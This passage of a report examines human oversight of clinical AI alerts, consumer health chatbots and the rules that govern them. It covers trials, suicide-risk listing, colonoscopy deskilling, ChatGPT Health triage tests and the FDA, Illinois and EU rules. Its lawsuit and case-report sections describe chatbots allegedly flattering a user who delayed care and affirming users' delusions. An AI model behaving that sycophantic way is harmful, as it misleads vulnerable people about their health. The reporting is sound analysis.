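Four days after that study ended, a group that included three of its authors began a randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda's 16 clinics. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

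Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult during the earlier study and kept what they had learned, which would make the tool look less effective. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

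An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases, which must include at least 484 where the clinician had followed at least some of the advice.

The flagging arrangement requires clinicians to make the final decision, and by the panel's standard these clinicians often decided badly. Some may have had reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that a human decision after a flag will be better than the flag.

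### A monthly list of veterans at risk

The US Veterans Health Administration has used a suicide-risk model since 2017 in a programme called REACH VET. Once a month, the model ranks each facility's patients using their diagnoses, medication, use of care and past suicide attempts, and lists the top 0.1%. In 2021 this came to about 6,800 patients a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A fixed percentage keeps the workload predictable, but the number of patients listed does not rise when more of them are in danger.

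A coordinator at each facility passes the names to the patients' clinicians. The clinician reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient, and offers changes such as a safety plan or closer follow-up. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, report how far the names got:

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 |
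|---|---|---|
| Patients listed | 6,334 | 6,624 |
| Coordinator acknowledged the listing | 87% | 98% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% |
| Staff reached the patient | 32% | 61% |

Even after nearly two years of improvement, staff failed to reach about four in ten of the listed patients.

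The programme's effect is hard to measure because patients enter the list during a crisis, and many would improve without the programme. The share with a recorded suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after listing than in the six months before. McCarthy and colleagues compared this with patients just below the cutoff, whose share fell by 4 points, a difference of 6. When they applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, the share fell by 7 points among patients who would have been listed and by 3 points among those just below the cutoff, a difference of 4. Subtracting this from the 6 leaves only 2 points that can be credited to the programme, compared with 10 in a simple before-and-after comparison.

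After adjustment for age and sex, the estimated reduction was 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). Adjusting for these two characteristics more than doubled the estimate, which is odd, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Listed patients also completed slightly more outpatient appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan.

The evaluation found no reduction in deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years. The estimated suicide rate was 25% higher with the programme at 12 months (from 6% lower to 67% higher) and 8% lower at 24 months (from 32% lower to 24% higher). Both ranges include no effect. Only about 28 in 10,000 listed patients died by suicide within six months, and Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10%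 difference over a year would require 1.4 million patients.

They also suggest that the programme may work less well for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older men with more physical illness and to use more lethal methods. A service that measured its success by recorded attempts could miss this.

### Colonoscopy after AI arrives

A flagging system could also weaken the skill that people need to check it. To look for this effect, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI between September 2021 and March 2022, before and after their centres introduced detection software. According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then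 assigned colonoscopies at random.

Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports this fall of 6 percentage points with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software was introduced.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software's boxes and searched less carefully without them. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when the software was on. But a change of habit or attention seems more likely than the loss, within a few months, of a skill built up over years. The study that reported the fall also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. Random assignment began only when the software arrived, so it cannot make the earlier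 patients comparable with the later ones. A change in workload or in the reasons for referral that winter could have produced some of the fall.

A Norwegian study published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

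| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the change in the odds of finding a polyp lay between a 24% fall and a 12% rise, which makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely.

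The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the decline in unaided performance may fade after doctors stop using the software. Doctors at a hospital that keeps using it could still perform worse during an outage. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have depended on it. The Norwegian study ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

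Okumura and colleagues followed Japanese doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because improvement from three years of practice may hide a loss of skill. Nobody yet knows what happens to doctors who learn with the software from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* calls their later performance without the software the priority for research.

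### Why staff stop answering

The number of alerts and the work each one requires help explain why staff come to ignore some systems. In PRAIM, 110 radiologists using the software saw 2,233 warnings in about 20 months, or roughly one per radiologist per month. A typical examination covered by the safety net took 99 seconds to read. There were 11 warnings for each cancer found this way, so the radiologists spent about 18 minutes reading per cancer.

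The suicide-risk alerts at Kaiser Permanente would have taken much more time. At the looser threshold and half an hour per alert, clinicians would have spent about eight hours for each correct flag. Nurses had a similar reason to lose interest in the original Epic sepsis model, which raised about seven false alarms for every correct flag.

Penda's clinicians received far more alerts than the German radiologists. The typical clinician with AI Consult saw 395 patients in 11 weeks, and 35 to 45% of visits, or about 160 per clinician, produced a red alert at the first check of some part of the record. During testing, acknowledging one alert could also trigger a new check of a half-written section, which produced another alert. Penda fixed this fault and stopped the tool from requiring details that its clinicians did not normally record.

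Clinicians left some alerts unresolved for reasons other than fatigue. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, so good advice arrived too late to use. Others had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change their minds in front of the patient. The system also responded slowly when many clinicians used it at once. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and its coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

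At Vanderbilt, Walsh and colleagues found that interruptive alerts were far more effective than a passive icon. But a hospital that made every flag interruptive would soon lose that advantage if its staff began to close the alerts unread.

None of these studies directly shows alert fatigue. Penda's clinicians generally paid more attention over time. But among the tenth who left the most visits in red, the rate of such visits began to worsen again towards the end of the study despite the coaching, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had lost interest in the tool.

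### What a service can monitor

A service can easily count how often its staff reject a flag, but the count doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 52% of the warnings, and nobody will know how many of these rejections were right until the women have been followed for two or three years. A rejection rate near zero may mean that the flags are excellent or that staff accept them uncritically. Independent reviewers can distinguish between these explanations by examining a random sample of accepted and rejected flags, as the panel in Kenya did with 1,000 alerts.

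Services should also examine some cases that the system did not flag. Radiologists found the 20 cancers in German examinations tagged "normal" only because they still read those examinations. Services should also watch for sudden changes in the share of cases flagged, which may follow a software update or a new machine. Vara's models changed three times during PRAIM, so a service should record which version produced each flag.

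Running the system silently for some clinicians, as Penda did, shows how they behave without alerts. If clinicians who see the alerts leave as many problems uncorrected as those who do not, the alerts only take up time.

A hospital can monitor unaided performance by scheduling some sessions without AI and comparing the results over time. It would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. One doctor's figures will mostly reflect chance. In the Norwegian study, an experienced doctor's detection rate went from 14% before the software to 28% after its removal, but the second figure came from only 47 colonoscopies. Hospitals therefore need to pool results from many doctors before concluding that skills have declined.

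Response times can mislead if a service measures them only until someone clicks "acknowledge". In REACH VET, clinicians acknowledged 91% of listings in December 2018, but staff reached only 61% of patients. The time until someone speaks to the patient is more informative. An average or median can also hide the worst delays. If a clinic answers 90 of its 100 sleep alerts within two hours and the other ten, such as one raised on a Friday, only after a long weekend, its median is still two hours or less.

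A service should count the flags that are unanswered after a set time and make a named person responsible for them. The time limit can depend on the danger, perhaps an hour for a suspected stroke and a day for three nights of short sleep. For each overdue flag, that person can find out whether nobody saw it, somebody saw it and forgot, or the patient did not answer the phone.

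## When people interpret readings without an advisor

A hospital can make a named person responsible for every unanswered flag, but at home there may be nobody in that role. Someone who finds an odd blood result on a Sunday night, or who has no doctor, can ask a chatbot what it means. The only person who then checks the chatbot's interpretation is the one who needed help understanding the result.

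### What OpenAI launched in July 2026

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults in the United States, on free or paid plans, connect medical records from US hospital systems and data from Apple Health, which gathers readings from phones and wearables. An earlier version kept health in a separate part of the app, but more than 70% of its testers' health conversations took place elsewhere. ChatGPT can now use the connected data in any conversation, and it asks permission first unless the user turns the prompts off.

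Some of ChatGPT's functions report information, such as comparing a new test result with earlier ones or summarising what has changed since the last appointment, and the user can check the output against the original records. Other functions involve interpretation. OpenAI says its models can explain health information and recognise when a person may need professional care. One screenshot shows ChatGPT recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner because of the user's recent activity and a missed workout. Parasuraman and colleagues call this kind of recommendation decision selection.

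Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that the January version would stop short of formal diagnoses. That limit still allows a lot of interpretation, such as telling a user that her iron stores have fallen three times in a row and that heavy periods are a common cause. OpenAI describes the feature as "supporting, not replacing" professional care, but whether it replaces a doctor depends largely on whether the user goes on to see one.

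The feature could fill some gaps in the sensor's record for the woman with the sleep sensor. Her medical records may show bipolar disorder and a new antidepressant, and she may have mentioned the baby while asking about recipes. But OpenAI warns that a medication can stay listed after the user stops taking it. If her records still show a mood stabiliser that she stopped taking in the spring, ChatGPT could underestimate how worrying her short nights are.

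She also has to start the check herself. In OpenAI's description, the user asks a question or opens a page of recent trends, whereas the sensor alerted her unprompted. A woman who feels wonderful has little reason to ask why she is sleeping less.

### How many people ask, and why

In February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults. It found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Among all adults, 19% had used it to get explanations of medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 16% to help them decide whether to seek medical care. The 19% figure also covers diagnoses, so the share who had a test result explained may be lower.

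KFF (2026) put a different question to 2,480 adults in May: "How often, if at all, do you use" AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Every day | 7% |
| At least once a week | 13% |
| At least once a month | 9% |
| Occasionally | 31% |
| Never | 41% |

By this measure, about 60% of adults use AI for health at least occasionally, nearly twice the 32% in the earlier poll. People who once asked a chatbot about a rash probably chose "occasionally" when KFF offered it, since use is unlikely to have doubled in ten weeks. The trend is more reliable because KFF had asked about frequency before. KFF (2026) reports that monthly use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29%.

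Many users still see a professional. In the March report, 58% of those who had asked about physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. About 12% of all adults therefore asked about physical health and did not follow up, and 9% did the same for mental health. The poll can't show whether they should have followed up, because some will have asked about minor problems such as a cold, and KFF did not record what the chatbots advised.

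People have good reasons to ask a chatbot. Speed was a major reason for 65% of users. For 28%, a major reason was that test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider, a predictable effect of giving patients fast access to their records. Healthy people often have a result outside the reference interval, so a chatbot that explains this on a Sunday night may spare a patient two days of needless fear.

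Others use AI because they have trouble seeing a provider. The cost of seeing one was a major reason for 19% of users, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% compared with 14%). For people who cannot see a psychiatrist, it makes more sense to compare a chatbot with their realistic alternatives, which are a search engine, a relative, or waiting.

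### A test of advice on urgency

A person alone with a symptom or a reading most needs to know how soon to get help. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested the January version of ChatGPT Health on this question. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations, which gave 960 answers. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency.

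ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), it recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). It underrated others, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and the early stages of respiratory failure.

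A system that makes many errors in both directions is poor at telling the two groups apart, so making it more cautious would not fix both kinds of error. DHInsights (2026) also reports that the system sometimes described the danger correctly and then advised the patient to wait. A frightened patient might read only the last line and miss the contradiction that a doctor would notice.

The odds of a less urgent recommendation were also 11.7 times as high when the description played down the symptoms. If 10% of such cases would otherwise have received one, the share would rise to about 57%. People often play down their own symptoms, and someone in early mania may sincerely report feeling better than ever. Messages offering crisis support appeared inconsistently in cases involving suicidal thoughts.

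The 960 answers include 16 versions of each story, so the 52% rests on a fairly small set of cases, which the researchers may have chosen because they were hard. OpenAI has also changed its models since January. It says they have become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, and that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on its HealthBench Professional evaluation. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a general score does not measure how many emergencies the current version would underrate.

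### The same model with and without a lay user

The Mount Sinai cases came from clinicians, who know which details matter, whereas a patient may leave out an important one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

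| Answer | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people who used their own sources. The models could name a condition almost every time when given the whole scenario, so their knowledge was not the obstacle there. In the conversations, however, users gave incomplete descriptions, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition among several, they often left it out of their final answer. The models were less accurate on the level of care, which they got right only a little over half the time even without a user involved.

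Physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues also did worse with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone. But they had the training to judge its suggestions, while a lay user choosing between "tension headache" and "bleeding in the brain" has little to judge by except how convincing each sounds. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from AI was true, as were 69% of monthly users. The British result suggests that some of that confidence is misplaced.

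The participants were not ill and described symptoms they had only read about. Real patients can say where it hurts, though pain and fear may make their answers worse. The models are also old now. A newer model that asks for missing details could recover part of the loss, and connected medical records could supply a diagnosis the user forgot to mention, but neither would help much if the user rejects the right answer.

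Participants did about as well with a chatbot as they would have with a search engine. The experiment therefore gives people without access to a doctor no strong reason to avoid chatbots, but no reason to expect better decisions from using them either.

### A lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, is suing OpenAI in California. The account below is his side's, taken from the *Winters Complaint* (2026) by Tech Justice Law, which represents him.

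Winters had spent years seeing doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. In June 2024 he began using ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, such advice became rarer as his questions became more personal.

On June 4, 2025, he felt dizzy at home and typed his blood pressure into ChatGPT, which reported the difference between his sitting and standing readings. It then allegedly ruled out some illnesses, called others more likely and concluded that his vital signs were normal. Four days later, he had a worse spell while preaching. The complaint says ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. He stayed there for most of the next five weeks. When he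 wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT allegedly praised his choice as "incredibly brave".

On July 13 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had allegedly called the tenderness "not something dangerous". The complaint says his doctors attributed the clots to lack of movement and doubted that he had dysautonomia.

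If the allegations are true, a chatbot confidently diagnosed Winters from ordinary home readings and then kept attributing new symptoms to that diagnosis. The details in the complaint make the cause of his illness less certain than its summary suggests. Emergency staff examined Winters on June 8 and thought he was stable, and his hospital doctors said that small clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, the illness could have begun before his weeks in the recliner, and the chief harm would have been the delay in finding it. OpenAI's general position, which does not address his case, is that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that people should verify important information and discuss medical decisions with a healthcare provider.

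One lawsuit doesn't establish how often this happens. OpenAI estimates that 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. It has probably sent some of them to hospital in time, and those people have no reason to sue.

### When the chatbot agrees with a delusion

Winters could at least describe his dizziness accurately, whereas a person who is becoming manic or psychotic may unknowingly give the chatbot a false account.

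Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe such a patient in *"You're Not Crazy"*, a psychiatric case report. She was 26 and had never been psychotic or manic. After losing sleep, and while taking a prescribed stimulant, she came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her psychiatrists read the conversations and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and assured her she was not crazy. The delusions resolved in hospital with antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped that medication and gone back to the stimulant and the chatbot.

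Because the psychiatrists had transcripts of the conversations, their report is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than a patient's memory would be, but it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the illness. Sleep loss and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis, and a person who is already becoming ill may spend whole nights talking to a chatbot because she cannot sleep.

Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of a woman named Adams is suing OpenAI after a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut. The suit claims that ChatGPT validated her son's paranoid delusions, including that she was spying on him and that names on soda cans were threats. OpenAI did not address the merits of these claims in its statement.

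Both accounts describe a problem that appeared earlier in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, in which language models repeated clinicians' mistaken suggestions. Suppose the woman with the sleep sensor writes that she now needs only four hours of sleep a night and that her ideas are finally coming together. If the chatbot replies that she may be entering a period of unusual creativity, it is restating her own interpretation in more polished words. A psychiatrist would remember what happened the last time she slept four hours. With access to her records and sleep data, the chatbot might have the same facts, but it would still have to contradict a user who is enjoying the conversation.

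### What developers have changed

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, the company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to retrain its model, partly to stop it from affirming delusional beliefs. It also estimated that 0.07% of users, or 700 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. People also experience psychosis and mania without using chatbots, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse.

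Retraining changes the model's answer, but the user still interprets it alone. Some newer measures involve another person. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls under which software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained reviewers examines the case and can alert the parents by email, text message or phone notification. A month earlier, the company had said it was exploring ways for adults to message or call a saved emergency contact with one click.

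When a condition is rare, even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms, which is a reason to have someone review a conversation before an alert goes out. Imagine software that recognises 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Among a million users, 700 of whom show such signs, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag about 9,990, so only about 6% of its flags would be right. Without a reviewer, a user who was writing a fantasy novel might be flagged, and thousands of families would be wrongly told that a relative might be losing touch with reality.

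However, a reviewer sees only the conversation, and a trusted contact is usually a friend or relative with no clinical training. The contact can visit the woman and see whether she is dressed, talking fast or perfectly well, but also needs to know what to do next. This is why the relapse plan described earlier names both her husband and the psychiatrist. An alert designed to detect despair could also miss her, since a person in early mania may write nothing that looks like distress.

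## Rules and liability for the human interpreter

A psychiatrist who receives an alert about a woman's sleep has a professional duty to interpret it correctly, but her husband would have no such duty if he received it. The company that made the software may need a regulator's permission to sell it. The psychiatrist's duty and the company's need for permission both depend partly on how the law distinguishes reporting a reading from interpreting it.

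### The American test for decision-support software

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised on January 6 and corrected on January 29, explains the four conditions for this exemption. Software must meet all of them:

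1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

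The fourth condition comes closest to reserving interpretation for people. The FDA recommends meeting it by telling the professional in plain language what data the software used, how its developers tested it, and what information was missing for the patient. In one example from the guidance, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the condition because the doctor cannot read the full studies or see which best match her patient.

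Under the first condition, the law regulates some flags more strictly than some interpretations. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Software that measures how far a heart tracing varies from its baseline is therefore a device, even if a cardiologist does all the interpreting. But software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can be exempt.

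The rule makes sense if the aim is to regulate output that doctors cannot easily check. A doctor can read the same symptoms and laboratory values as the software, but she can't read through a week of heart tracings. But the rule is only a rough guide to what she can check. In another of the FDA's examples, software analyzes five intervals between heartbeats and recommends follow-up testing. The FDA still classifies that software as a device, even though a doctor could read five numbers in seconds.

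The 2026 revision also relaxed the third condition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change may encourage the over-reliance that the fourth condition is meant to prevent, because a doctor who sees only one possible diagnosis can accept it without having to choose between several.

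Critics had argued that the 2022 limits went beyond the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The process was also unusual because the FDA revised the guidance without seeking public comment, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

### Detection, diagnosis and urgency

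Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition whatever it does with the result, so the FDA regulates both software that highlights an abnormality and software that assesses its severity. The agency's device regulations put these in separate categories and put software that sorts scans by urgency in a third. Sorting software may notify a specialist that a scan needs attention, but it may not mark a place on the image or remove any scan from the queue. A radiologist still reads the scans it did not flag and may find what it missed.

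Urgency affects whether the FDA regulates software, even when no image is involved. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same software if the prediction is for an event in the next 24 hours. Alerts for sepsis or stroke are also devices, and the Epic sepsis model fits that description.

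The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Cooley objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace paper. The experiments with radiologists described earlier are better evidence that automation bias affects medicine, but they did not compare hurried readers with unhurried ones, so the claim that urgency increases the bias is plausible but poorly supported.

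### Wording a sleep alert

Congress also exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product can track sleep and show the user her own baseline without becoming a medical device. It can also suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual reading. But the message must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or treatment recommendation, or be part of continuing alerts meant to manage a disease.

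The table applies these conditions to messages that the woman's sensor might send. The FDA has not ruled on any of them.

| Message | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You slept 4.5 hours. Your average is 7.5." | Wellness report | Gives a reading and a personal baseline |
| "Your sleep is outside your usual range. Talking to a health professional may help." | Wellness report | Suggests an evaluation without naming an illness |
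| "Your sleep is abnormally short." | Medical claim | Calls the reading abnormal |
| "Short sleep can be an early sign of mania." | Medical claim | Names a condition |
| "Ask your psychiatrist about a sedative today." | Medical claim | Prompts a treatment decision |

The product's purpose matters as well as the wording. If the company advertises the sensor to people with bipolar disorder as a way to catch episodes early, even the first message becomes part of monitoring a disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of ambiguities in the new policy. One might be whether the same permitted message becomes a continuing alert if it is sent three mornings in a row.

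A company that wants to avoid device regulation has a reason not to mention mania, which is what this woman needs to know about. The vaguer message suits most customers, since most people who sleep badly for three nights are not becoming manic. But it would be much less useful to her than the relapse plan she wrote with her psychiatrist.

An alert that goes only to the psychiatrist falls under the decision-support rules instead. In one FDA example, software that tracks the average daily steps of a patient with lung disease and offers the doctor a list of follow-up options can be exempt. Software that reports average sleep and suggests a phone call or an appointment might be exempt too. But software that uses daily wearable readings to predict a hospital stay for heart failure is a device, and software that predicts mania would probably be one as well.

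The FDA has already moved the boundary between wellness products and medical devices for blood pressure. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes a warning letter that the FDA sent the wearable company WHOOP in July 2025 about its blood pressure feature. Six months later, the FDA listed a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure as an example of a wellness product, if the company has validated the readings and makes no medical claims.

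As written, the rules are stricter about advice to patients than about advice to doctors, because software that gives patients recommendations about disease cannot meet the third condition. But the FDA may leave general chatbots largely alone. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, on products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT: "we're not going to outrun that lion." He said the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. A chatbot that explains a blood result to someone with no doctor could therefore face less scrutiny than software that explains a heart tracing to a cardiologist.

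### State laws on AI in therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. Companies may not offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The ban does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

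A licensed professional may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for some supporting work, such as preparing therapy notes or finding trends in anonymised data. She remains fully responsible for everything the AI produces. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, she must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get explicit consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

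Under the Act, a psychologist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". She may use an AI-generated treatment plan if she reviews and approves it, but she might break the law by using software that flags a client as possibly depressed. A flag such as "Your client slept 4.5 hours" is safer because sleep duration is not a mental state, while "probable early mania" looks like the kind of detection that the Act forbids.

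The Act also omits physicians from its list of licensed professionals, so these limits may not apply to psychiatrists. For the same reason, a literal reading could bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, though the legislature is very unlikely to have intended that.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 (2025) restricts mental health professionals largely to administrative uses of AI and bars companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Utah's House Bill 452 (2025) allows mental health chatbots, so a chatbot there can interpret a user's mood without a professional. The chatbot must disclose that it is not human, and the law limits what companies can do with users' data.

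### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that triages emergency patients and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. A sleep monitor sold to warn of mania would probably qualify, but one sold for general fitness would not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the hospital using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

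These duties go further than the Illinois rule on responsibility, because they cover what the overseer needs to do the job. But being aware of automation bias may not prevent it, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A developer might satisfy much of it with clear instructions, a warning about over-reliance and an override button, even if doctors rarely use the button correctly.

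Hospitals and developers have more time to prepare than the EU AI Act originally gave them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Those laws continue to apply in the meantime.

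### Following a wrong flag and ignoring a right one

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the harm. Following or disagreeing with the software does not by itself determine whether a doctor met that standard.

Suppose an AI system flags "probable early mania" and the psychiatrist prescribes a sedative without calling the patient. The woman, who had been awake with a colicky baby, takes it and falls on the stairs. A court would ask whether a competent psychiatrist would have spoken to her first. Now suppose the flag was right, but the psychiatrist dismissed it and the woman spent her savings during a manic episode. The psychiatrist's defence would be much stronger if her notes showed that she called, heard about the baby and arranged a follow-up call than if they showed only a click on "dismiss".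 To win her claim, the woman would also have to show that an earlier response would probably have prevented the loss.

Lawsuits may still push doctors towards accepting flags. A doctor who correctly dismisses a false flag gets no credit in court, because that patient has no reason to sue. If she dismisses one of the few true flags, she leaves a dated record of her mistake. A judge who sees only that record may think the warning was obvious. The hospital can help by recording how often its flags are wrong.

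Suing the software company can be difficult too. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises that its schemes cover care involving AI and that a manufacturer may be liable if its system fails or malfunctions. But if a manufacturer discloses that only 12% of its flags are correct, the hospital should expect about seven in eight flags to be false. The patient would need to show that the product was defective, and one wrong flag is not enough to show that.

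An opinion article in September 2026 reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI. The article is not an official count, and naming AI in a claim does not establish that AI caused harm. British rules may change soon. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

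### When the reviewer takes the blame

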